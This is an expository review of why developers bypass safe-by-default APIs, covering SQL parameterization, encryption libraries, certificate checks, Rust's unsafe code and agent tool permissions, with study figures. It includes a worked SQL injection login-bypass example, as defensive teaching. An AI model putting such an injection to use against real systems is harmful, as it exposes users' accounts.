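# Why developers bypass safe-by-default APIs, and what that implies for agent tool design

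## Safe defaults, how developers bypass them, and proposed explanations

A safe-by-default API (application programming interface) is a set of functions that a software library offers to programmers, designed so that ordinary use is safe and a developer has to ask for unsafe behaviour. Such APIs exist for many risky jobs, including querying a database, managing memory and encrypting files, but developers often do these jobs without them. This counts as a bypass even if the developer doesn't know that a safer way was available. Explanations for bypasses go back to the 1970s and differ on whether the problem lies in the default, the developer's priorities, the interface, or who has to do the extra work.

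A login page gives a small example. Suppose a website keeps its accounts in a database table called `users`, and looks for a row that matches both the visitor's name and a scrambled form of the password. (Real login code handles passwords with more care, but the query is what matters here.) In Python, a developer might write:

```python
query = ("SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
         "' AND password_hash = '" + pw_hash + "'")
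cursor.execute(query)
```

The program joins the pieces into one command in SQL, the language that most databases use. For a visitor who types `alice`, it works. For a visitor who types `alice' -- ` into the name box, the database receives this:

```sql
SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = 'alice' -- ' AND password_hash = '...'
```

The visitor's quotation mark ends the name early. The two hyphens start a SQL comment, so the database ignores the rest of the line, which contains the password check. The visitor logs in as Alice without her password. This attack is called SQL injection.

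The second version is a parameterized query:

```python
cursor.execute(
    "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password_hash = ?",
    (name, pw_hash))
```

Here the query text is fixed, with a question mark in place of each value, and the program sends the values separately. The database determines the command's structure from the fixed text alone, so nothing in a value can change that structure. Given the same hostile input, the database looks for a user literally named `alice' -- `, finds none, and the login fails. The developer did not have to clean the input or even know about the attack.

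The function `execute` accepts both versions because each passes it an ordinary string. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, an article by Google's security engineers, identifies this acceptance of ordinary strings as the root cause of injection attacks, and Google has replaced the plain string in its own query interfaces with a restricted type. In a parameterized query, a placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table or column name. A developer who wants to let visitors sort a list by whichever column they like therefore has to assemble part of the query text, and doing that safely takes extra lines of code to check the choice against a fixed list.

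Memory-safe languages apply safe defaults to an entire programming language. In C and C++, the programmer decides when to free memory and must make sure that no other code uses it afterwards. The Google article describes a programmer who fixes a memory leak by adding a line that frees an object, but creates a vulnerability because code elsewhere in the program still reads that object. Java and Go free memory automatically once nothing refers to it, and Rust's compiler checks the ownership of each object. Rust also has an escape hatch, a documented way to bypass a safe default: code marked `unsafe` can do things that the compiler cannot check. Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2024) that programmers can contain unsafe code by keeping it in one small module, such as a linked list, and asking experts to review only that module. Kern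 also said that a large program might query a database in tens of places, while a large C or C++ program follows pointers to memory in thousands or tens of thousands.

A developer can call the right encryption function and still choose the wrong settings. Traditional libraries require developers to choose a key size and a mode of operation (how a cipher handles a message longer than one block), and some of the options are insecure. Simplified libraries such as NaCl, Keyczar and cryptography.io remove many of these choices. *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017) compared three simplified libraries with two conventional ones. In its May 2016 figures, PyCrypto, a conventional library, had about 25 million downloads, cryptography.io had about 10 million, and PyNaCl, which makes NaCl available in Python, had about 46,000.

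### Three kinds of bypass

The joined-string login query can get into a program in several ways, and what would have prevented it depends on which.

A developer may bypass the safe option because she doesn't know it exists. She might have learned to query databases from a tutorial that joined strings, and because the code worked, she had no reason to look further. Improving the design of a function she has never heard of won't help her. She needs to come across the parameterized form, whether in the documentation's first example, in the template for a new project, or as the only form the function accepts.

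Or the developer used the safe option wrongly. She puts a placeholder in for the password but still joins the name into the text:

```python
cursor.execute(
    "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
    "' AND password_hash = ?", (pw_hash,))
```

This is misuse, and the query is as vulnerable to attack as the original. The developer may well believe she has followed the advice, so another reminder that security matters gives her no reason to recheck the query. An interface that rejects the joined string would stop her immediately.

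The developer may instead have known about the safe option and declined it because the deadline was close or the page needed that sortable column. *The Developer is the Enemy* (Wurster and van Oorschot, 2008) gives an example from the web language PHP, which once escaped incoming data automatically, marking characters such as quotation marks so that a database would not treat them as part of a command. PHP did this before it was clear where the data would go, and escaping that suits a database is wrong for a web page. Many developers therefore wrote code to strip the escaping out, and lost the protection with it. Telling such developers about injection attacks does little, because the safeguard was interfering with their work. The remedy has to make the safe option do the job, reduce the effort it takes, or give developers a stronger reason to make that effort.

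Someone who reads the finished program usually cannot tell these histories apart. The first and the last produce the same line of code.

### Four explanations

The oldest of the four explanations comes from work on protecting files in shared computers. Two of the eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) bear directly on bypass. "Fail-safe defaults" means that a system should refuse access unless somebody has granted it. They argued for this partly because a legitimate user will complain if a designer forgets to grant a permission, whereas perhaps nobody will notice if the designer forgets to forbid something. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in and people inside may use only in an emergency. "Psychological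 acceptability" means that a protection mechanism should be easy enough to use, and match users' own idea of what needs protecting closely enough, that they routinely apply it correctly. On this account, we should expect developers to write the joined-string query when the unsafe path is the easier one. Saltzer and Schroeder were not writing about programming libraries, but later advice on security interfaces draws on a long line of such work, which *Don’t forget your classics* (2021) traces over 45 years.

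Wurster and van Oorschot argue that security specialists, who habitually ask how an attacker might get round a new protection, should ask the same about developers. In their account, developers concentrate on the feature in front of them and generally pick the library that is easiest to use. Employers rarely measure them on the security of their code, so taking care over security brings no short-term reward. To change this, they suggest making secure tools pleasant to use, rewarding developers for using them, or mandating them. They also propose warnings that a developer cannot suppress, so that dealing with a warning becomes part of finishing the task.

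The paper's best evidence is historical. Programmers had many tools for finding buffer overflows, a kind of memory error, but few were widely used. Operating systems then began to block the execution of data and randomize the layout of memory, which did far more good and required almost no effort from application developers. This comparison supports building protection in. It is weaker support for the claim about priorities, since developers who cared a great deal about security but had never heard of the tools wouldn't have used them either. The paper argues from examples and includes no measurements of developers.

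In their 2016 reply, *Developers are Not the Enemy!*, Green and Smith blame the designers of security libraries for treating every programmer as an expert. They argue that ordinary software engineers can't be expected to know the pitfalls of cryptography, so a library that requires this knowledge is badly designed. They propose ten principles, which are summarized in *Usable Crypto APIs*, a guideline page from the German university H-BRS. A security interface should be easy to learn without cryptographic expertise and hard to misuse, with safe, unambiguous defaults and visible errors when something is wrong. It should also be powerful enough to meet the developer's other requirements, which PHP's automatic escaping was not. One principle is to provide a testing mode with reduced security, because Green and Smith think developers have a legitimate need for one. This gives developers an escape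 hatch, with the risk that somebody leaves the testing mode on.

Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid (2019), in *Usability Smells*, compared the ten principles with the problems developers report. They collected 2,491 Stack Overflow questions about seven encryption libraries and sorted the 2,317 relevant ones into 16 recurring issues, such as missing documentation and requests for example code. Many of the issues matched a principle that the library had not followed, though some fell outside all ten. This is reasonable evidence that the principles describe real difficulties. But everyone who asked was already trying to make a library work, so the sample excludes developers who never found one or decided against using it.

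The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both want secure interfaces to be the easiest ones to use, and both doubt that training can turn every programmer into a security expert. They differ over the developer who has a clear, well-made safe option but must still spend an extra hour on it. Wurster and van Oorschot expect her to skip it unless somebody rewards or compels her. Green and Smith's principles help less in that case, because the interface is no longer the obstacle.

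*So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) makes an economic argument that applies to that extra hour. It defends ordinary computer users who ignore advice on passwords and fraudulent websites. If advice lowers a person's yearly chance of falling victim by Δp, and victims suffer harm H, following it is worthwhile only if the yearly burden is less than Δp × H. Herley takes an attack that catches 1% of users a year, with each victim losing ten hours. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would have to take less than 0.98 seconds a day, or users as a group would lose more time to the advice than to the attack. Users often escape much of the financial loss as well. American rules capped a bank customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer at $50 if the customer reported it within two days, and several large banks promised full refunds. Herley argues that security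 advice creates an externality, a burden that falls on someone other than the person who causes it, because the people who issue advice treat the user's time as free.

Extending this argument to developers requires one more term, for the share of the loss that comes back to the person who writes the code. Let *c* be the extra effort of the safe option, Δp the amount by which it lowers the chance of a breach, H the total loss from a breach, and *s* the developer's own share of that loss, through a damaged reputation, a lost bonus or a ruined weekend. She gains by choosing the safe option when

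*c* < *s* × Δp × H

In a hypothetical example, the safe option takes two more hours at $100 an hour, so *c* is $200. It lowers the chance of a breach by one percentage point, and a breach would cost $500,000 in total, so the expected saving is $5,000. That is well worth $200 to the company and its customers. But if the developer bears 1% of the loss, her own expected saving is only $50, and she is $150 better off skipping the safeguard. She would be better off using it if the extra work took 20 minutes, or about $33, or if she bore 5% of the loss, which would make her expected saving $250.

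Extending Herley's argument from users to developers changes its conclusion. He found that advice to users often does society more harm than good, because millions of people have to follow it every day. A developer does the extra work once, and everyone who uses the program benefits, so bypassing the safe option can be sensible for the developer and harmful to everyone else. The inequality assumes that the developer knows about the safe option and has some idea of the risk, so it doesn't cover developers who never came across the option or who think they have already used it correctly. It can also fit any behaviour after the fact, because one can always say that a developer who refused must have thought the effort too great. To test it, a researcher has to measure or change the effort, or the developer's share of the loss, independently of the choice. Herley complained that hardly any data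 existed on how often the attacks succeed.

The explanations differ in what they say should work, and so in what would count against them.

| Explanation | What should reduce bypass | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and acceptable defaults | Making the safe behaviour the one that occurs when the developer does nothing | Developers switch off a safe default about as often as they used to leave an optional one off |
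| Developers' priorities | Mandates, rewards and checks that developers cannot suppress | Training alone produces a large and lasting improvement |
| Interface design | Fewer security decisions and visible errors | Developers make as many security errors with a simple library as with a complex one |
| Effort and share of the loss | Less extra work, or a larger share of the loss for the developer | Uptake stays the same when the extra work falls sharply |

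More than one explanation in the table can be right, since each fits some kinds of bypass better than others. Interface design most naturally explains misuse, while the economic argument most naturally explains deliberate refusal. Defaults have the widest reach because they also protect developers who never think about safety.

### Agents, tools and permission prompts

Similar choices now arise in software that a language model operates. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is a function that the model can call, presented to it as a name, a description and a list of inputs. To call a tool, the model produces the tool's name and a value for each input. The surrounding software then runs the function and returns the result to the model. In an example request on the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog, the tool is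 `search` and its one input is "otters".

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. In *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, put downloads of the MCP software kits at more than 400 million a month. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the protocol's design as client-host-server. The host is the application that runs the model, such as a coding assistant. The server is the program that supplies the tools, and a client inside the host connects the two.

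A permission prompt stops an agent until a person allows or refuses an action. The tools chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't prescribe how users interact with tools, so whoever builds the host decides that.

In an agent system, three parties can bypass a safeguard. The developer who builds the agent decides which protections to switch on, the user answers the permission prompts, and the model picks a tool and fills in its inputs. The login query example applies to agents almost unchanged. A tool whose single input is a string of SQL will take any command the model writes, just as `execute` takes any string, while a tool that accepts only a user's name and places it in a parameterized query prevents the model from rewriting the command. It is less clear how far the explanations apply to agents.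 Herley's inequality applies to someone who bears both the effort and some of the loss, which describes the developer and the user much better than the model.

### What each kind of study can show

Researchers can scan thousands of released programs and count insecure calls. These counts show how common each fault is in code that people use. But the counts cannot reveal root causes, as Acar and colleagues point out, because the code contains no record of what its author knew or wanted. Download counts have the same limitation.

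Controlled experiments give better evidence about causes. Developers who choose a simplified encryption library for their own projects may be more careful than others, so comparing their code with everyone else's would not isolate the library's effect. Acar and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning each of 256 Python developers to one of five libraries, largely at random. They also asked participants to imagine an app for volunteers in dangerous places whose devices might be confiscated and hacked, which made participants think about security from the start. Because participants did not choose their library, the experiment can measure misuse but not how often developers overlook or reject a safe library. Drop-out also complicates the comparison, because more participants quit with some libraries than with others. The researchers assigned more new participants to the groups with higher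 drop-out, which evened out the numbers, but people who finish with a frustrating library may be more skilled or more stubborn than those who finish with an easy one.

Interviews and surveys are the most direct way to learn why developers deliberately reject a safe option, since developers can describe the deadline or missing feature that led them to do so. The answers depend on memory and candour, and it is easier to tell a researcher "the library was too complicated" than "I did not care". Developers also cannot explain why they passed over an option they had never heard of, although an interviewer can at least find out that they did not know about it.

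Before-and-after records follow real projects through a change, such as a new warning, a deprecation notice or a different default. The developers are doing their own work and nobody has told them to think about security, so these records avoid the main source of artificiality in the experiments. But other events in the same months can also affect the results, such as a new language version, a famous breach or a company hiring a security team. The evidence is most convincing when the change reached only some projects, or when the fault disappeared as soon as the old function stopped working.

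## How often safe options go unused in released code

Across studies, researchers have found a missing or broken safeguard in 3% to 88% of the released programs they examined. The rate depends on the task the code performs, which programs they examine and what their detector counts as a fault. Rates are highest for encryption, partly because those studies exclude programs that don't use it.

### Encryption

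Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, downloaded 145,095 apps from Google Play in mid-2012 and kept those that used Java's encryption functions, about one in ten. They dropped apps whose only encryption was in popular third-party libraries, such as advertising and game platforms. Their tool, CryptoLint, traced the key and other settings for every encryption call back through each app's compiled code to find where they came from. It finished analyzing 11,748 apps, and 10,327 (88%) broke at least one of six rules.

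| Rule | What happens otherwise | Apps that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not encrypt in ECB mode | Equal blocks of text give equal blocks of ciphertext | 7,656 (65%) |
| Do not use a constant encryption key | Anyone who downloads the app can extract the key | 3,644 (31%) |
| Do not use a non-random starting value in CBC mode | Equal messages give equal ciphertext | 1,932 (16%) |
| Use at least 1,000 rounds to turn a password into a key | Guessing passwords becomes cheap | 1,636 (14%) |
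| Do not start the secure random number generator from a constant | An attacker can predict its output, including any keys | 1,629 (14%) |
| Do not use a constant salt (extra data mixed into a password) | An attacker can prepare one list of guesses for every user | 1,574 (13%) |

The rule against ECB (electronic codebook) mode accounts for the most violations. AES, the standard cipher, encrypts data in blocks of 16 bytes. In ECB mode, the library encrypts each block separately with the same key, so identical blocks produce identical output. An attacker who knows that a message is either 32 As or 16 As followed by 16 Bs can tell which it is by checking whether the first two encrypted blocks match. With a secure method, she could do no better than guess. CBC (cipher block chaining) mode mixes each block with the encrypted block before it, and the first block with a random starting value.

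A Java developer asks for a cipher by name, and may leave the mode out:

```java
Cipher.getInstance("AES")                    // no mode named: ECB
Cipher.getInstance("AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding")   // CBC mode, named explicitly
```

Of the 7,656 apps that used ECB, 5,656 got it by default because the developer left the mode out, and 2,000 specified it explicitly. This is the reverse of a safe-by-default API, since developers had to write something extra to get the safer behaviour. Egele and colleagues conclude that developers did not know what the default was. This is plausible because the documentation didn't tell them, but a developer who knew the default was ECB and didn't mind would have written the same line. A better default would have solved only part of the problem, because 7,294 of the apps studied (62%) would still have broken another rule even if none had used ECB.

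Java still defaults to ECB when code asks only for "AES", as Firouzi, Mansuri and colleagues (2024) note in *From Struggle to Simplicity with a Usable and Secure API*. They read 400 Stack Overflow posts about Java encryption and found that 127 either used ECB or named no mode. Those posts are a source of example code, so the count doesn't measure how often released programs do the same.

A violation is weak evidence of how much thought a developer gave to encryption, as one of the apps that Egele and colleagues examined by hand shows. The developer of an open-source password manager first used ECB, but put two random bytes in front of each password to disguise it. This protected only the first 14 bytes, because the rest of a longer password went into a second block with no randomness. A later version used CBC with a fixed starting value, and a still later one used random starting values but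 took them from Java's ordinary random number generator instead of the secure one. The developer spent two years improving the encryption, yet a scanner would have flagged the early versions just as it flagged apps whose developers had never thought about encryption.

Experience with the library did not seem to help much either. Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Developer Experience in Using Java Cryptography*, found at least one misuse in 1,682 of 2,324 open-source Java projects (72%). They traced each encryption call to the developer who last changed the line. Of 1,578 developers, 440 always used the functions correctly, 647 never did, and the rest had a mixed record. Developers who had written more encryption code did not get a larger share of it right, which counts against the idea that practice alone prevents misuse. However, the amount of code a person has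 written is a poor measure of what they know about cryptography, and the researchers did not check how many of the reported misuses were real.

In *To Fix or Not to Fix*, Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) ran CogniCrypt, the detector that Hazhirpasand and colleagues had used, on 936 open-source Java projects developed mainly by companies' employees. Only 210 used encryption functions, and 185 of those (88%) had at least one misuse. This matches the Android figure only by coincidence, because the two studies applied different rules. For instance, CryptoLint accepted 1,000 rounds for turning a password into a key, while the later study counted anything under 10,000 as weak, so the same code could pass in 2013 and fail in 2022.

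The researchers then drew 157 of the reported misuses at random and read the code. They could not judge 31, and they classed 93 of the other 126 (74%) as genuine violations of the rules, but many of these did not obviously endanger anyone. Nine had nothing to do with security. For example, one project used MD5, a broken hash function, to check that a program had not accidentally changed an array. Another 13 were deliberate mistakes in the test files of code-checking tools. In 22 cases the program kept a secret in a Java string, which it cannot reliably erase from memory, but some developers had no easy alternative because another interface supplied the secret as a string.

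Wickert and colleagues reported 55 misuses to the projects' maintainers, without saying which ones they thought mattered, and received replies about 22. One project fixed the fault. Maintainers dismissed 15 reports, for reasons such as "MD5 is used to generate test data" or that customers never received the affected component. They reached no decision on five, and for one they asked the researchers to supply a fix. The replies fit the manual review, which had already found many harmless cases. But the maintainers were judging their own programs, and dismissing a report is much less work than fixing the code. The 33 unanswered reports may have concerned harmless misuses, been neglected or never been read.

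### Certificate checks

When an app connects to a server over TLS, the encryption behind https addresses, the server presents a certificate. The app has to check that a trusted authority signed the certificate and that it names the right server. If either check is missing, whoever controls the Wi-Fi network can pose as the server and read what the app sends, including passwords. Android performs both checks by default, so when one is missing, it is usually because a developer wrote code to replace it.

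Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues tested non-browser programs for *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012) and found broken checks of servers' identity in Amazon's and PayPal's payment libraries, several online shopping carts and Chase's mobile banking app. The data-transfer library cURL has a setting for checking the server's name, with a safe default of 2. The developers of an Amazon payment library tried to switch the check on by setting it to `true`, but cURL treated `true` as 1, which switched the check off. PayPal's developers introduced the same fault while updating a library whose checks were already broken. Both teams misused a safeguard they knew about and wanted, whereas developers of other programs had disabled the checks deliberately, some of them for testing. The study collected cases and gives no overall rate.

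That year, Sascha Fahl and colleagues scanned the code of 13,500 popular free Android apps and judged 8% open to attack. They also selected 100 apps and attacked them through their own Wi-Fi access point, using either a certificate they had signed themselves or a valid one for an unrelated site. The attack worked on 41. In *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (2020), Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues repeated the scan with a newer tool on 15,000 apps and flagged 36.7%.

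*Okara* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the newest large measurement, tested popular apps from Google Play and from AppChina, a Chinese app store, in their latest versions as of March 2025. An AI model operated each app by tapping buttons and filling in forms, while the researchers' server intercepted the connections and offered bad certificates. Of 37,349 apps, 8,374 (22.4%) accepted one. The faults had persisted for a median of more than 1,300 days.

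| Study | Apps | Method | Share judged vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahl and colleagues, 2012 | 13,500 | Scan of the code | 8% |
| SMV-Hunter, 2014 | 23,418 | Scan, then a live test of suspect apps | 6% flagged, 3% confirmed |
| Oltrogge and colleagues | 15,000 | Scan, including code that may never run | 36.7% |
| Yang and colleagues | 37,349 | Live attack on every app | 22.4% |

The table doesn't show a trend, because the samples and detectors changed each time. Oltrogge and colleagues' tool could not detect whether an app ever ran the faulty code. In Threatpost's *Research Shows Serious Problems With Android App SSL Implementations*, the security researcher Jon Oberheide pointed out that many developers include an option to turn off certificate checks while debugging, which the released app never uses. SMV-Hunter's results suggest that this can matter a lot, since live tests confirmed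 only 726 of the 1,453 apps it flagged from their code.

Live tests, by contrast, miss faults in parts of an app that the tester never reaches. *Experimenting with SSL Vulnerabilities in Android Apps* (2015), a post on the security research blog Bentham's Gaze, describes nine apps that a code scan correctly flagged and a live test missed. In seven of them, the fault was in ACRA, a library that sends crash reports. In a trial with 100 apps, Yang and colleagues' tool detected about 90% of the apps that human testers had successfully attacked, so their 22.4% is probably a little low for the apps they sampled.

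The app's own developer often did not write the faulty check and may never have made a decision about certificates. Yang and colleagues traced 41% of the vulnerabilities to third-party libraries. *Racing for TLS Certificate Validation* (2024) reports that some code replaces Android's default check for the entire app, so one faulty library can expose connections that the developer had set up correctly.

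Oltrogge and colleagues also counted apps whose developers had switched off a safe default. Since 2016, Android developers have been able to change connection security settings in a configuration file. Of 1,335,322 apps, 99,212 had such a file, and about 89% of those weakened a default, mostly by allowing unencrypted HTTP. The apps that weakened a default make up less than 7% of the total, because most apps had no such file.

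HTTP gives a fairer test, because apps built for Android 9 or later can't use it unless the developer allows it. Of 565,910 such apps, 84,060 (15%) allowed it in the configuration file and 174,369 (31%) used a separate, older setting to allow it everywhere. At least 54% therefore kept the safe default, though some of those developers would have used encryption anyway. Many of the exceptions look accidental or unnecessary. For example, 8,935 apps allowed HTTP even though the servers offered working encrypted connections. Another 1,609 had pasted in an unedited sample from an advertising library's documentation, including the placeholder address `example.com`.

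Google announced in 2016 and 2017 that its app store would reject apps with certain broken certificate checks. Oltrogge and colleagues later submitted 18 test apps with these faults, and the store accepted 16.

### Database queries

None of these studies counted database queries, and their rates can't be used to estimate how many queries are built from strings. The ECB figure, for example, largely reflects an insecure default that database queries don't have. Developers also sometimes legitimately have to build part of a query's text, which makes string-built queries harder to count than uses of ECB.

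A placeholder can't stand for a table name, so `SELECT id FROM ?` is an error. If a developer writes `ORDER BY ?` and passes the value `name`, the SQLite database runs the query without an error but sorts every row by the same constant word, so the list comes back in no particular order. A placeholder also can't stand for a keyword such as `DESC`, which reverses a sort. A list of values needs one placeholder per item, so the program has to generate the right number of question marks.

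Checking a visitor's sort choice against a fixed list looks like this:

```python
SORTABLE = {"name": "name", "newest": "created_at DESC"}
query = "SELECT id, name FROM users WHERE team = ? ORDER BY " + SORTABLE[choice]
cursor.execute(query, (team,))
```

The visitor's choice only selects an entry from the list, and the developer wrote the text that enters the query. An unexpected choice causes an error before the program contacts the database. But a scanner that flags every query built by joining strings would flag this one, along with the row of question marks. To distinguish these two from the vulnerable login query, the scanner has to trace each joined piece back to its origin, as CryptoLint did with encryption keys.

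Many developers rarely write SQL because they use an object-relational mapper, a library that turns ordinary code into parameterized queries. These libraries can't express every query, so they usually offer a raw-query method too. In Django, a Python web framework, this method is `raw()`, which accepts SQL text and a separate list of values. It is safe if the developer passes the values in the list and vulnerable if she joins them into the text. Prisma, a JavaScript library, has separate methods for the two uses. `$queryRaw` turns inserted values into parameters, while `$queryRawUnsafe` accepts any string. A count of `raw()` calls would therefore mix safe and unsafe queries, while a count of `$queryRawUnsafe` calls would show how often developers chose the method marked as unsafe, though some of those queries might be harmless.

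### Unsafe code in Rust

Unsafe code is much easier to count in Rust, because a developer has to type the word `unsafe`. Evans, Campbell and Soffa (2020), in *Is Rust Used Safely by Software Developers?*, compiled 15,097 packages from Rust's central repository, about 81% of those registered in September 2018. Of these, 29.4% contained unsafe code directly. The share was 52.5% among the most downloaded packages, partly because these more often connect to C libraries or need the extra speed. More than 90% of packages had fewer than ten unsafe blocks. Such limited use is roughly the containment that Kern recommended, though a small unsafe block can still do a lot of damage.

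A package also relies on the code in its dependencies, the other packages it uses. Evans and colleagues found that 38% of packages had no unsafe code of their own but depended on a package that did. Only 27% had none in either place. (The remaining 35% had some of their own, a somewhat higher share than in the direct count.)

These figures probably overstate the exposure, since a package may depend on another without calling its unsafe parts. The researchers therefore also traced which functions could call which. When they could not tell which function a call would reach, they ran the analysis twice, assuming first that the unknown function was unsafe and then that it was safe. Between 45% and 54% of packages contained only functions that never led to unsafe code. The analysis counted Rust's standard library as safe, although it also contains unsafe code.

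A second count, in June 2019, covered only the most downloaded packages. The number of unsafe blocks had stayed the same in 82% of them, risen in 10% and fallen in 8%. The two counts were only ten months apart, and the second left out packages that became popular in between.

An unsafe block is not necessarily a fault. Some jobs, such as controlling hardware, are impossible without one, and the developer may have checked the code carefully. Still, whoever typed `unsafe` has at least asked the compiler to allow what it would otherwise forbid. The other counts give no such evidence, because a scanner that finds a joined SQL string or a cipher with no mode can't determine whether the author knew of a safer way. The developers of the 38% of packages that merely inherit unsafe code, however, may not know it is there.

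## Experiments that gave developers different libraries and advice

Researchers have given similar developers different libraries, instructions or warnings and compared the code they wrote. Developers who were trying to write secure code made fewer mistakes with simpler libraries, and most fixed their mistakes when a warning supplied the correction. When nobody mentioned security, most developers left it out, even when a safe function was available.

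### Five encryption libraries

Acar and colleagues emailed about 52,000 people who had contributed Python code to projects on GitHub. Of the 1,571 who agreed to take part, 256 finished with usable results. Each worked with one of five libraries, either a conventional one (PyCrypto or M2Crypto) or a simplified one (cryptography.io, Keyczar or PyNaCl).

Of the 256 participants, 149 had symmetric tasks, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts. They had to create a key, store it in a password-protected file, and encrypt and decrypt text. The other 107 had asymmetric tasks, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. They had to create a key pair, store the private key, encrypt and decrypt text, and check a certificate.

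Two reviewers scored every solution, and a third settled their disagreements. A solution counted as working if it ran without errors, passed the tests and completed the task. Only working solutions received a security score, and a solution with even one unsafe choice, such as ECB mode or a constant salt, counted as insecure. The table shows the results for the symmetric tasks.

| Library | Simplified? | Reached the final survey | Odds of working code | Odds that working code was secure |
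|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | No | 48 of 136 (35%) | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | No | 36 of 157 (23%) | 0.26 | 2.2* |
| cryptography.io | Yes | 48 of 136 (35%) | 1.7* | 19 |
| Keyczar | Yes | 26 of 136 (19%) | 0.10 | 25 |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 34 of 136 (25%) | 1.6* | 11 |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The table shows odds relative to PyCrypto's, which it sets at 1. If one in five PyCrypto solutions were secure, the odds would be 1 to 4. Odds 19 times as high would be 19 to 4, meaning about 83% of solutions were secure. An asterisk marks a difference from PyCrypto that could easily be due to chance.

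All three simplified libraries led to much more secure code than PyCrypto. Part of the reason is that Keyczar and PyNaCl don't let developers choose a cipher or mode, so nobody could choose a bad one. The size of the advantage is uncertain, especially for Keyczar, where the data are consistent with odds of secure code from 6 to 95 times PyCrypto's.

Keyczar did best on security and worst at producing working code. The 37 people who finished with it had 91 tasks between them and produced 23 working solutions, 18 of which were secure. Its documentation was an 11-page technical report with a few abbreviated examples, and the library had no public function for creating a key. One participant commented, "Your documentation is bad and you should feel bad." A developer who can't get a secure library to work will probably switch to one she can use, and then the secure library doesn't protect her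 users.

Participants rated PyCrypto's usability for the symmetric tasks at 64 out of 100, close to the 67 they gave cryptography.io and PyNaCl, although the code they wrote with it was the least secure. Developers' satisfaction with a library is therefore a poor guide to whether they use it safely.

Example code affected the results too. Participants who pasted code had about three times the odds of producing a working solution, but some of what they pasted was insecure. Eleven PyCrypto participants used DES, an obsolete cipher, and nine of them named blog posts or Stack Overflow answers that contained insecure code. The top search results for encryption with PyCrypto used DES. M2Crypto also lets developers choose a cipher, and its official documentation had no examples, but the top search results for it used AES, which is secure, and no M2Crypto participant chose an insecure cipher. The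 researchers did not assign the search results at random, but the freedom to choose a cipher can't explain this difference, since both libraries allowed it.

Missing features undid part of the simplified libraries' advantage. Keyczar and PyNaCl had no function for storing a key under a password, so participants had to improvise one. PyNaCl participants often ran the password through an ordinary hash function, which lets an attacker test guesses quickly. The cryptography.io library had a simple layer called "recipes" and a low-level layer called "hazmat". The recipes covered most of the symmetric work, but the asymmetric tasks mostly required hazmat. Asymmetric solutions were less secure than symmetric ones in cryptography.io, but more secure in the other four libraries. This is some of the experiment's best evidence that the number of choices matters, because participants using the same library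 did worse when they had to make more decisions.

Only 22% of the participants who had the certificate-checking task wrote a check that worked, and none wrote a secure one.

Across all the libraries, developers wrongly believed that 78 of 396 working solutions (20%) were secure. No library made this mistake significantly less common. Experience with Python or with the assigned library did not noticeably improve security either. A security background may have helped a little, but the difference could be due to chance. A simpler library gives developers fewer ways to go wrong, but those who do go wrong may still get no sign of it.

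### Advice at the moment of misuse

For *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (2018), Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues modified PyCrypto so that it printed a warning whenever a running program created a weak cipher or hash. The warning identified the fault ("You are using the weak encryption algorithm RC4"), the file and the line number. It also described the risk and included replacement code and instructions for turning the warning off. Because the library printed the warning, developers did not need to install a separate tool or know that one existed.

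The experiment reused Acar and colleagues' scenario and symmetric tasks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to the ordinary or the modified PyCrypto, and 53 finished with valid results. With the modified version, 11 solutions triggered a warning, and the developers then made 8 of them secure. With the ordinary version, 22 solutions would have triggered a warning, and the developers made only one of them secure. The odds of a fix were therefore 56 times higher with the warning. Overall, 51% of solutions were secure with the modified library and 27% with the ordinary one.

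An effect this large is unlikely to be chance, but the figure of 56 would have fallen to about 27 if one more person in the ordinary group had fixed their code. The dropout rate was also higher in the group with the modified library (90 of 115, or 78%) than in the ordinary group (34 of 62, or 55%). Only five of those 90 had seen a warning, so the warnings can't account for most of the gap, but the people who remained in the two groups may not have been equally skilled.

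The warning appeared in only half of the insecure cases in the group using the modified library. For example, it did not detect a constant starting value or cover asymmetric encryption, which four participants used even though the tasks didn't call for it. Its effect on mistaken confidence was mixed. In the encryption task, everyone who saw a warning judged the security of their final code correctly, compared with 66% in similar cases without one. In the key-storage task, 73% of judgements were correct with the modified library, while all were correct with the ordinary one. This may be because some developers take the absence of a warning as approval.

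Participants saw the warning for the first time, during a single session. Gorski and colleagues did not test whether developers would keep heeding it if warnings appeared every day, as they can in a company's workflow.

### Asking for secure passwords

Both encryption experiments drew participants' attention to security from the start. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues gave 20 computer science students up to eight hours to add user registration to a social networking site. They asked half of the students to store the passwords securely. They gave the other half no such hint and told them that the study was about the usability of Java tools.

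A website should not store the passwords themselves, because anyone who copies the database could then log in as any user. It should store a hash, a scrambled form that nobody can directly turn back into the password. The function that makes it should be slow, and a random salt should give two users with the same password different hashes. Half of each group used Spring, a web framework that comes with a function for all of this. The other half used JSF, a framework that leaves the work to the developer. In Spring, the difference can be as small as this:

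```java
user.setPassword(password);                   // plain text
user.setPassword(encoder.encode(password));   // salted, slow hash
```

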